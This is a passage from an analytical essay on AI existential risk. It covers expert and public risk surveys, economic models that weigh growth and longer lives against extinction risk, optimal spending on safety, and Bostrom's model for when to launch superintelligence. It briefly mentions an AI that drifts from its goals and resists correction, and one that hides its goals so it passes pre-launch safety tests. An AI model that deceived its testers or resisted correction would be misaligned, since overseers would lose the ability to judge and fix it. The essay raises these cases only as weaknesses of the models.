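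The least worried participants also knew least about the theory of AI safety. In the full sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. Field concludes that teaching these ideas should come first in any discussion of the risks. But the results don't show that sceptics would change their minds if they read more, because participants who were already worried may have read about safety for that reason. The most worried participants knew slightly less than others about ordinary machine learning. The survey included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship.

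A more direct test suggests that many would not. Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, brought worried AI experts together with sceptical forecasters and paid them to understand each other's arguments. Neither side's estimate of the risk by 2100 changed much. But their estimates were closer for later centuries, and over the very long run both sides put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 30 to 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when AI would become dangerous. This matters for policy, because a danger centuries away leaves far more time to prepare.

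### How much weight the numbers can bear

Forecasters have no past cases of superintelligence to check their estimates against, as an insurer has with house fires. Experience won't correct the estimates much either. If the world survives until 2100, that will be consistent with a risk of 1% and with one of 50%, and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to check. A figure such as 10% is best read as a summary of how worried someone is after considering the arguments.

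Estimates also depend on who is asked. At the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience put the risk at 50.5% on average before the discussion, about three times the average among AI researchers. People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are not typical, and the audience answered a slightly different question from the researchers.

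The AI Impacts surveys face a milder form of this problem. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI would be less likely to reply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points instead to a bias toward optimism about progress, because people who are optimistic about a field's potential are more likely to work in it. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that her critics underestimate how robust the method is.

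Missing replies could have made the latest survey's average of 18% several times higher than what researchers in general believe, but they couldn't have produced that average if researchers in general thought the risk negligible. If the 90% who did not answer would have given 9% on average, half the figure of those who did, the true mean would be about 10%. If all of them would have answered zero, it would still be almost 2%.

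Agreement between many sources can also be misleading. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question and got the same figure as the human median. The models learned from human writing, including reports of these surveys, so their answer adds almost no evidence beyond the surveys themselves.

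Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check, and forecasters have often expected progress to be slower than it was. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. The AI Impacts dates have also moved earlier with every survey. Forecasters who use all the available evidence should move their dates earlier about as often as later, so repeated moves in one direction suggest that they were too cautious, though there have been only three.

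This is a good reason to expect AGI earlier than the median forecast, but a weaker reason to raise the probability of catastrophe. Faster progress does increase the danger by leaving less time for work on alignment. But the superforecasters in that tournament may still be right that people will keep control of AI, even though they were wrong about mathematics. They put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% among the AI experts. Their general forecasting skill deserves some weight, though their poor record on AI progress makes it hard to know how much.

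Survey researchers also usually ask how likely a catastrophe is, and rarely how far that probability could fall, which matters more for deciding when to launch. The Delphi study comes closest to measuring this, because its experts expected practical precautions to roughly halve the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI. But they were judging precautions in general, not delay, and each may have had different precautions in mind.

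### What the public thinks

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults. About 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% said it was somewhat or very likely to become so advanced that people could no longer control it. Among those who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful.

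The public's answers are hard to compare with those of experts. A researcher who puts the risk at 10% thinks AI will probably not destroy humanity, so she would have no reason to call it likely. If the public uses "somewhat likely" in its usual sense, it is much more pessimistic than the median researcher. But some people may use the phrase for any risk that worries them.

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that in a later poll with softer wording, conducted in September 2026, about two thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. The figure may be higher because AI researchers had issued warnings in the preceding days, but the wording could also explain it, since a person can consider a risk moderate without thinking the event likely.

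The public is also less hopeful than experts about AI's benefits. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults. Experts know more about what AI can do, but many chose to work on it because they thought it would do good, and they are less likely than most people to lose a job to it.

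## Putting growth, lives and near-term losses in the same units

A survey can show how likely people think a catastrophe is, but not how much risk is worth taking for faster growth or longer lives, or how that risk compares with widespread job losses. Economists compare these by converting gains and losses into money or years of consumption (a person's spending on goods and services).

The conversion relies on the value of a statistical life, the amount of money policymakers put on preventing one expected death. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying and would each pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, and US government agencies use values of about this size when they write safety rules. The figure describes how people trade money against small risks, not what anyone would pay to avoid certain death.

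### Growth against a yearly risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) used this value to calculate how much extinction risk people should accept in return for growth. In his simplest model, consumption per person grows at a rate g while AI runs, and each year there is a probability δ that everyone dies. People choose in advance how many years, T, to run the AI, after which both the growth and the risk stop.

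If consumption starts at c₀, it reaches c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity survives is e^(−δT). Let u(c) be the utility, or wellbeing, that a person gets from a year of consuming c, and count death as zero. Jones simplifies further by having all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, so the best T is the one that makes this product as large as possible:

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by g × c. If u′(c) is the utility of one extra dollar, the gain is g × c × u′(c). The extra year also carries a probability δ of losing u(c), which is a cost of δ × u(c). People should keep the AI running while the gain exceeds the cost, and stop when the two are equal:

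u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Dividing u(c) by u′(c) turns utility into dollars, and dividing by c turns the dollars into a multiple of a person's annual consumption. Population size doesn't matter here because it multiplies the gain and the cost equally.

For an American with 40 years left to live, $10 million comes to $250,000 a year. Average consumption in Jones's calculation is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, then g/δ is 10, and people should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption instead of six.

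A year of life becomes more valuable as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for another dollar. How fast this happens depends on risk aversion, γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. With γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. With γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

| γ | Value of a year of life (today's c = 1) | Consumption when it reaches 10 | Years of AI | Total risk |
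|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8√c − 2 | 2.25 | 8.1 | 8% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

With γ = 1, the value of a year of life rises so slowly that people would stop only after consumption had grown 55-fold, and they would accept a one in three chance of extinction to get there. With γ = 2, they would stop after four and a half years, when consumption was 57% higher. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model*, a forum post, gives people's measured risk aversion as about 1.5, and the row for 1.5 applies Jones's formula to that figure. The result is much closer to the cautious rows than to the first row.

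The yearly risk, δ, matters just as much. If δ is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below the starting value of 6, so people should never turn the AI on, for any of these values of γ. Jones describes his 1% and 2% as "completely made up", and nobody knows the true risk well enough to choose between them. With γ = 1, the best policy could therefore be to run the AI for forty years or never to turn it on.

### Why longer lives count for more than infinite wealth

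With γ = 2, even an infinite increase in wealth justifies only a limited risk. The utility function is u(c) = 7 − 1/c, with today's consumption equal to 1, so utility is 6 today and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. Suppose the alternative is to stay at today's level forever. A launch that kills everyone with probability p and otherwise brings infinite consumption is then worthwhile if (1 − p) × 7 is more than 6, which means p must be below one in seven, or about 14%.

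Staying at today's level is an unfair comparison, though, because people would keep getting richer without advanced AI. Jones's fuller model includes this growth. In the model, people decide once whether to adopt AI permanently, and all the extinction risk comes at adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, growth is either 10% or infinite, and the death rate either stays the same or halves. The table shows the risk cut-off in each case.

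| γ | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, same death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ = 2, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the cut-off by only about two percentage points, while halving the death rate raises it by 24 points. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), Jones said that growth of 10% a year would be "just as good as a singularity", since everyone would end up extremely rich either way.

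Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension*, explains why the cut-offs with longer lives are near 25%. If someone has a 1% chance of dying each year and gives each later year 1% less weight than the one before, the total weight of her remaining years is 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years. Halving her death rate raises this to 1/(0.005 + 0.01), or about 67 years. If money makes little difference to her, she should accept the gamble when (1 − p) × 67 is more than 50, which means any risk p below 25%. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra dollars do, at least in this model, because each year brings about as much utility as the last.

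This is the best argument in Jones's paper for accepting a substantial risk, but it holds only if AI halves death rates immediately and medicine would otherwise make no progress. If AI lowered the death rate by only a tenth, the 50 years would become about 53, and longer lives alone would justify a risk of about 5%. If ordinary research would have achieved the same reduction thirty years later, only those thirty years of lower death rates should count as a benefit of AI. Clinical trials and other obstacles that slow medicine would also reduce the benefit.

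Lower death rates also make the population larger, and Jones adds up the utility of everyone alive. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model*, a forum post, tests how much this matters by starting from a cut-off for acceptable risk of about 30% and supposing that AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The cut-off becomes 52% if the benefit rises in proportion to the number of people, 36% if it rises with the logarithm of that number, and 8% if the benefit of extra people diminishes faster still. The acceptable risk therefore depends on how much a larger population is worth, which is a moral question that economic data can't settle.

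The model may also undervalue wealth. Infinite consumption adds little utility in Jones's model partly because it means an infinite quantity of the things people can already buy. Houlden, citing the economist Philip Trammell, points out that new products may raise the ceiling on utility. The richest person a thousand years ago could not buy antibiotics. If AI led to inventions that raised the ceiling from 7 to 14, the cut-off in the simple example with γ = 2 and no other growth would rise from 14% to 57%.

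### Growth without AI, and the value of a pause

Jones's first model has no growth after the AI stops, which makes stopping look worse than it would be. Houlden added growth of 2% a year whenever AI isn't running. With γ close to 1, AI growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, which lowers the total risk of extinction from 31% to 14%. In another case, running the AI at all is no longer worthwhile. The change is smaller when AI brings much faster growth, because by the time people turn it off they are so rich that another 2% a year adds little.

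Houlden also allowed people to pause before starting to use AI, and assumed that AI would become safer in the meantime. He first tested a six-month pause, with AI bringing growth of 30% a year and a yearly extinction risk of 1%. The pause lowers that risk to either 0.95% or 0.9%. It is worthwhile only if γ is fairly low, and then only if people give enough weight to the future or the risk falls to 0.9%. In the best case the pause raises the value of the future by 3.27%, and in the worst it lowers it by around 0.4%. Pausing can lose value because it delays the 30% growth by six months.

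In the second test, people choose how long to pause, and the risk falls by about 10% or 20% for each year they wait. At the slower rate, a five-year pause would reduce the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause would reduce it to 0.27%. Houlden originally found that people would choose to pause only if the risk fell quickly and either γ or the discount rate was low. A low discount rate means that later years count for almost as much as earlier ones.

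In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in these results. The program had found pauses that were better than slightly longer or shorter ones, but it had not checked whether a very different length would be better still. It could therefore miss a long pause that was worthwhile if a short one did more harm than good. With the error corrected, some pause is best in cases where the original table showed none. This makes the original post poor evidence against pausing. Houlden left the old figures in place below the correction, so people who cite the table may repeat the error.

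Neither test shows that a pause would make AI safer. Houlden assumes that it would, and warns that a pause without safety research probably wouldn't. Waiting would also be more valuable if the model included what people might learn about the size of the risk in the meantime.

### How much to spend on lowering the risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway and calculates how much a country should spend to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% chance of extinction is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger comes within twenty years, this could justify spending around 5% of GDP every year until then.

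Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the people it threatened. The comparison shows that people will make large sacrifices to avoid deaths, but not that they chose the right amount, and Jones doesn't claim that they did.

The $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the risk entirely, and no amount of money may be able to do that. The best level of spending depends on how much safety each dollar buys. Jones expresses this as

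s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income to spend, δ is the extinction risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. He uses 180 for V, based on a more recent consumption figure of $56,000 a year. The effectiveness of spending, η (eta), is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. If η is only 0.01 and the risk is 1%, spending 1% more would lower the risk to 0.9999%. The right side is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, and the country should spend about 1.8% of its income.

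In Jones's main example, a 1% risk of extinction arrives in ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years, or 1.58 years of GDP in total. This leaves a third of the removable risk (0.5^1.58 = 0.33), so the chance of extinction falls from 1% to about 0.67%.

The best amount to spend on safety work is zero if the work reduces risk too little. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar in the main example prevents about three dollars of expected loss. If safety work were a fifth as effective, the first dollar would prevent only about 60 cents of expected loss, and later dollars even less. Spending nothing would also be best if safety work were as effective as in the main example but the original risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

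Jones ran the model 10 million times with different inputs, including risks between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and optimal spending was at least 1% in 86.5% of the runs. These figures exclude future generations, and including them would strengthen the case for spending.

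The 65% is the share of runs in which a country should spend at least 1% of GDP, not the probability that it should. Jones drew the inputs for these runs from ranges he had chosen. For effectiveness, he treated every value as equally likely, from useless to removing 99% of the removable risk with one year's GDP. Someone who thinks that safety research is mostly unproductive would choose a lower range and get more runs in which the country should spend nothing.

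Gilson (2026) puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year. Safety researchers probably could not use that much money well at short notice, because they would first need to find and train many people. In Jones's formula, the first dollars are always the most productive, so it does not account for this problem. Jones's more modest claim, that the right amount is far above present spending, is easier to defend, because even a risk well below 1% can justify substantial spending if it is effective.

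Companies have little reason to spend this much themselves. A company that slows down to make its AI safer bears the cost, while nearly all the benefit goes to other people. Jones suggests a government could tax AI chips and use the money for safety research.

### A near-term loss on the same scale

The same values can be used to compare a near-term loss with an extinction risk. The following figures are illustrative and don't come from any study. Suppose each person consumes $40,000 a year and AI lowers that by 5% for ten years. Each person loses $2,000 a year, or $20,000 in total. Since a 1% extinction risk costs each person $100,000, the loss is as bad as a 0.2% extinction risk.

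Preventing this loss for certain would be worth as much as lowering the chance of extinction by 0.2 percentage points. For someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 10%, the whole risk is fifty times as bad as the loss. But a policy against extinction isn't always the better choice. If it lowered the chance only from 10% to 9.9%, it would be worth $10,000 a person, half as much as preventing the loss.

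Suppose the same total loss falls on a tenth of the people, who each lose half their consumption. The average loss is still $2,000 a year. But with γ = 2, the utility of a person whose consumption halves falls from 6 to 5 (7 − 1/0.5). Averaged over the whole population, that is a loss of 0.1 a year. When everyone loses 5%, the loss is 1/0.95 − 1, or about 0.053 a year. The concentrated loss is about twice as bad, though the dollar total is the same.

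The table shows the extinction risk that would be as bad as each kind of loss, calculated with the full utility function instead of by adding up dollars.

| γ | Everyone loses 5% for ten years | A tenth of people lose half for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.21% | 0.40% |
| 3 | 0.22% | 0.60% |

A higher γ weakens the case for AI in two ways. It reduces the value of making people much richer, and it gives more weight to losses that fall heavily on a few people. To be consistent, someone who uses γ = 3 to argue that growth can't justify much extinction risk should also worry more about workers who lose most of their income.

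The losses would count even more if they fell on people who were already poor. With γ = 2, a dollar is worth four times as much to someone who consumes $20,000 a year as to someone who consumes $40,000. So far the employment data show nothing as bad as a 5% loss for everyone, and the young people whom firms have not hired make up much less than a tenth of the population.

Near-term gains fit on the same scale. Acemoglu forecasts a 0.66% rise in productivity, which would add $264 a year to consumption per person if all of it reached consumers. If the gain lasted ten years, it would be worth $2,640 a person, about as much as removing a 0.03% risk of extinction. If it lasted forty years, it would be worth about as much as removing a 0.1% risk. Ordinary economic effects of AI could therefore easily outweigh a tiny change in extinction risk, but they would have to be very large to outweigh a change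 of several percentage points.

### Where the method is weakest

The value of a statistical life is estimated from small risks, and scaling it up to large ones can give absurd answers. At $10 million a life, removing a 50% chance of death would be worth $5 million, which is more than most people will ever have. The utility function with γ = 2 avoids this because it accounts for people getting poorer as they pay. The table gives the share of consumption that people would give up for the rest of their lives to remove an immediate risk.

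| Risk removed | By simple multiplication | With the utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 60% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 300% | 75% |

Simple multiplication is therefore accurate enough for a 1% risk but not for a 10% risk. For large risks, the result also depends heavily on whether people are paying to avoid the risk or being paid to take it. The same function implies that people would give up 37.5% of their consumption to remove a 10% risk, but would want three times their present consumption to accept one. No amount of money would persuade them to accept a risk above one in seven.

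The inputs are another weakness. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, split the probability of an AI catastrophe into four parts: that transformative AI arrives, that it takes over the important decisions, that its goals are bad from the start, and that good goals go wrong later in a way nobody can correct. To their knowledge, nobody has yet asked experts for these four probabilities, so they use illustrative numbers of their own.

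Some of Growiec and Prettner's examples have similar risks but very different benefits. They argue that explosive growth requires AI to take over decisions, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold it back, so the largest benefits depend on a good takeover. If all four probabilities are 50%, the chance of catastrophe is about 19% and the chance of a good takeover is about 6%. If AI is certain to arrive, has an 80% chance of taking over and has only a 10% chance of each kind of bad goal, the chance of catastrophe is about 15% and the chance of a good takeover is about 65%. A single figure for the risk, such as those collected in surveys, is therefore not enough to decide whether a launch is worthwhile.

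They also criticise Jones for treating the danger as a one-off event. An AI system that starts with good goals might drift away from them later, for instance when it builds its successor, and might then resist correction. With γ = 2 and the other inputs of Jones's fuller model, infinite consumption justifies a single extinction risk of up to 7.1%, but only about 0.15% a year if the danger returns every year and nobody can turn the AI off. Jones's first model has a yearly risk, but it assumes that people can end it whenever they like, which would be hard to do with a superintelligence.

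An average person's choice can also hide disagreement between rich and poor. With γ = 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes $20,000, and 13 to someone who consumes $80,000. If AI brings 10% growth and a 2% yearly risk, people should run it only while a year of life is worth less than 5 years of consumption to them. The poorer person would want to run the AI until she consumed about $34,000, while the average person and the richer one would never want to start it. Jones told SIEPR that the entrepreneurs who build AI may also be more tolerant of risk than most people, so their willingness to go ahead is weak evidence of what everyone else would choose.

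People who survive could still end up worse off. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) describes a case in which the total gains from AI are large enough for the winners to compensate the losers, but households would still veto its development if they could. The households risk losing their income to AI and can't buy shares in the companies that gain, because founders and private investors hold them. Suppose AI is equally likely to double or halve a household's consumption. The household's expected consumption would rise by 25%, but with γ = 2 its expected utility would fall from 6 to 5.75. Households could be protected against this if they could buy enough of the shares or if a government actually paid the compensation, but a calculation of total gains doesn't assume that either happens.

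Some harms have no obvious price. Someone rejected by a biased hiring program loses wages, which the method can count, but she may also object to being treated unfairly, even if she soon finds an equally good job. Losing work can damage a person's health and standing as well as income. Any comparison that begins with consumption is likely to give such harms too little weight. It is also likely to understate the harm of a permanent dictatorship, including one whose subjects were rich.

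Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. Extinction may be worse because a society can recover from losing a tenth of its members, and because extinction would also prevent future generations from existing.

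Finally, the method leaves out consent. Economists infer the value of a life partly from the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs, which they can usually refuse. Nobody could refuse the risk from a superintelligence that someone else launched, and most people would receive no payment for it. Governments also impose small risks without asking each person, for example when they build roads, but voters can remove a government and courts can order it to pay damages, which would be impossible if a company's launch caused human extinction.

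## When it would be best to launch superintelligence, for people alive today

Jones found that longer lives could justify far more risk than greater wealth could. Bostrom (2026) bases his argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on longer lives. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now, and asks when launching superintelligence would be best for them.

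Bostrom compares building superintelligence to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, while some critics compare it to Russian roulette. The operation could kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will kill him fairly soon. He might do well to wait for a better surgeon, though he could die in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom hopes superintelligence would cure the diseases that kill most of them and reverse ageing.

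### Launching now or never

Suppose people have 40 years left to live on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of failure, launching now gives people longer lives on average than never launching when

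(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This means x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If success added only 20 years, the 1,400 would become 60 and the cut-off would be 33%.

At a 97% risk, the two averages are equal only because a 3% chance of an extremely long life makes up for a 97% chance of dying immediately. Very few people would take that gamble, and Bostrom does not call the risk acceptable. He uses this model as a first step, and writes that even his fuller analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

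He is less cautious in the working paper, where he writes that it "becomes clear" that people can expect to live longer if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. The online version, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, has "plausible" instead of "clear", which is easier to defend because the conclusion depends on how much superintelligence would extend people's lives.

### Waiting for a safer launch

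People could also launch later, after more work on safety. Let p be the risk of catastrophe at launch, and suppose that safety work reduces it at a rate k a year. A fraction m₀ of people die each year before the launch and a fraction m₁ after a successful one, so life after success lasts 1/m₁ years on average. Each extra year of waiting has these effects:

- The launch becomes safer, which adds kp/m₁ years to the average life.
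- People get another year of ordinary life first, which adds 1 year.
- A fraction m₀ of people die before the launch and lose their chance of a much longer life, which costs m₀(1 − p)/m₁ years.

The best time to launch is when the gains equal the cost. Multiplying everything by m₁ gives kp + m₁ = m₀(1 − p), and therefore

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

People should wait while the risk is above this level and launch once it has fallen that far. With m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400 and k = 0.1, the level is about 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, it takes about 9.5 years to get there. The appendix to Bostrom's paper has the same result in the form of a waiting time, where p₀ is the risk today:

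t = (1/k) × ln[p₀(m₀ + k)/(m₀ − m₁)]

His own figure for this case is 9.4 years, because he assumes the risk falls by exactly 10% a year, which makes k about 0.105. The table shows the effect of launching earlier or later than the best date when k = 0.1.

| Years of waiting | Risk at launch | People who die while waiting | Average remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 700 years |
| 5 | 30% | 12% | 866 years |
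| 9.5 | 19% | 21% | 899 years |
| 20 | 7% | 39% | 807 years |
| 30 | 2.5% | 53% | 666 years |

In this model, waiting 30 years is worse than launching immediately at a 50% risk, because more than half the people alive today would die before the launch.

The best wait is short if safety work is very slow, and also if it is very fast. These are the results for a starting risk of 50%:

| k | Best wait | Risk at launch |
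|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | None | 50% |
| 0.05 | 8.7 years | 32% |
| 0.1 | 9.5 years | 19% |
| 0.5 | 4.8 years | 5% |
| 2 | 1.9 years | 1% |

When k is 0.02, a year of waiting lowers the risk by about one percentage point, but 2.5% of people die in that year, so it is best to launch at once. When k is 2, the risk falls so quickly that little remains after two years. The best wait is longest for values of k in between, when each year still makes the launch noticeably safer but reducing the risk takes many years.

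A low starting risk also favours an early launch. With k = 0.1, launching immediately is best if the risk is already below 19%. Long waits are best only when the risk is very high and safety work is slow. For example, if the starting risk is 95% and falls by 1% a year, the formula gives a wait of about 31 years. The table in the online version gives 14.3 years for this case, which appears to be a copying error because 14.3 years is the correct answer for a starting risk of 80%.

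In the online discussion of the paper, a reader worried that people would repeat the calculation every year and always find a reason to wait longer. The formula avoids this because the risk is lower each time while the cut-off stays the same. Bostrom points out that real people might keep postponing the launch anyway.

### What else changes the date

Bostrom adds several considerations to the basic model one at a time. The table shows how each addition changes the best launch time when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The waiting times come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the other columns follow from the same formulas.

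| Model | Best wait | Risk at launch | Cut-off for launching now rather than never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 9.4 years | 19% | 97% |
| With a 3% discount rate | 11.3 years | 15% | 44% |
| And life twice as good after success | 6.7 years | 25% | 72% |
| And risk aversion over years of life | 8.4 years | 21% | 61% |

A 3% discount rate greatly reduces the value of very long lives, because the later centuries count for almost nothing. An ordinary remaining life of 40 years is worth about 18 years after discounting, and a life of 1,400 years is worth only about 33. A successful launch then less than doubles the value of people's remaining lives, so the 97% cut-off falls to 44%. The best launch date moves much less than the cut-off, because people who can wait for a safer launch don't need to accept such high risks anyway.

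If life after a successful launch would be better as well as longer, people have a reason to start it sooner. When only the length of life counts, discounting the future lengthens the best wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. But when life would also be twice as good, discounting shortens the wait from 9.2 to 6.7 years, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

The prospect of a better life justifies only so much hurry. Even if life after a successful launch were infinitely good, people with a 3% discount rate who faced a 50% risk of failure should still wait about 3.6 years before launching. They would lose that life if the launch failed, so they would want a better chance of reaching it.

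To account for risk aversion, Bostrom uses γ = 0.26, based on health economists' estimates of how quickly extra years of life lose value. Someone with this γ would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double their lifespan, which many people would surely find reckless. With γ = 0.8 they would accept only 13%, and the cut-off in the last row would fall from 61% to 23%. The health economists' estimates may describe choices between ordinary lengths of life well enough, but applying them to a gamble between immediate death and a life of 1,400 years is a large extrapolation.

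### Why the best time to pause may be late

In the model so far, the risk falls at a steady rate, but Bostrom thinks that safety work will be most productive just after AGI becomes possible. Until then, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess what AGI will be like. Once it exists, they can test it directly and perhaps use its abilities to speed up their own work. He expects weeks or months of very fast progress, then about a year of fast progress, and slower progress after that as the easier problems run out.

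In several of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year in the first of these stages, 25% in the second and 5% in the third. By the basic formula, waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk is above 2% in the first stage, 8% in the second and 32% in the third.

Suppose that the first stage lasts four months and the second a year, and that a newly built system has a 20% risk. The first stage reduces the risk to about 13% and the second to 10%. Progress then slows, and 10% is far below 32%, so people should launch after a 16-month pause. A system that began with an 80% risk would still have a 40% risk by then, so people should wait another four or five years.

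A year of delay leads to about as many deaths whether it comes before or after AGI exists, but in this model a year of delay afterwards usually improves safety more. Bostrom sums up the resulting advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause before they deploy it fully.

The first half of this advice, hurrying to build AGI, is much easier to follow than the second, pausing before launch. He says the leading AI company is only a few months ahead of its rivals, so it might have to choose between launching early and losing its lead. In the example, a company that hurried to build AGI and then couldn't pause would launch at a risk of 20% instead of 10%. He also lists many ways in which a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. The case for hurrying therefore depends on the pause happening, which he assumes in the model.

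Researchers could also use the pause to test the system. In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the new system is. Its risk could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely, so the estimate starts at the average, 50%. Researchers test the system repeatedly as they make it safer, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. Passing a test at the start lowers the estimate to about 20%, and failing raises it to about 80%. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and to keep working on it if it fails, rather than to fix a launch date in advance.

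These tests detect a terrible system fairly well but are poor at distinguishing a system with a 10% risk from one with a 20% risk, since the first passes 90% of the time and the second 80%. A more serious weakness is the assumption that dangerous systems usually fail. An AI system that hid its goals until after launch, as Carlsmith fears, would pass nearly every time, and each pass would make people more confident in it.

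### Whose risk of dying sets the date

The best time to launch depends heavily on the death rate before launch, m₀, which the basic model probably sets too high for the next decade or two. The model assumes a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, based on an average of 40 remaining years of life. But about 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is around 0.8% of the world's population. With this rate, the formula lowers the risk at which it is best to launch from 19% to about 6%, and lengthens the wait from 9.5 years to about 21.

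That overcorrects, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they get older. The best date for them probably lies between the two. Still, fewer of them would die in the first years of waiting than the basic model implies, and Bostrom recommends launching in those years.

The best date also varies from person to person. With k = 0.1 and a starting risk of 50%, someone with 10 years left to live should want to launch almost immediately. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 13 years, until the risk is 14%. A healthy 20-year-old should want to wait even longer, because she is very unlikely to die in the next few decades.

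Rich and poor people's interests conflict too, because people whose lives are bad now have more to gain. With a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, someone whose life would become ten times as good should want to launch after about 4 years, while someone whose life would become longer but no better should want to wait about 11. People in poor countries also tend to have fewer years left to live, even though they are younger on average.

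Giving extra weight to the worst-off therefore usually favours an earlier launch, but this depends on who counts as worst-off. If the worst-off are the people with the fewest years left, the old get priority and the best launch date is earlier. But someone might think that a person who reaches about 70 has already had a full life, and that the worst-off are those who die young. The young would then get priority, and the best wait would be considerably longer.

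Bostrom rejects the idea that years beyond 70 add little. He suspects the idea appeals to people because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their remaining time highly, but it doesn't settle how much priority they should have over people who may never reach 80.

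With better medicine, everyone would lose less by waiting. If ordinary research, or AI well short of superintelligence, raised the average remaining life from 40 years to 100, it would be best to wait nearly 18 years, until the risk at launch had fallen to about 8%. Bostrom agrees that effective treatments for ageing could justify a long delay. A reader complained that he models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely such treatments are. Bostrom replied that progress on longevity had been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he sees as another reason to hold any pause as late as possible. The complaint is fair, because a good chance of such treatments within 20 years would weaken the case for an early launch.

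The death rate can also belong to humanity as a whole. Bostrom cites a simpler model that Binder published in 2021, in which the aim is for humanity to survive, and individual lifespans don't matter. Waiting is costly because something else might wipe out humanity first, such as an engineered pandemic that superintelligence could have prevented. If m is the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, the best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to

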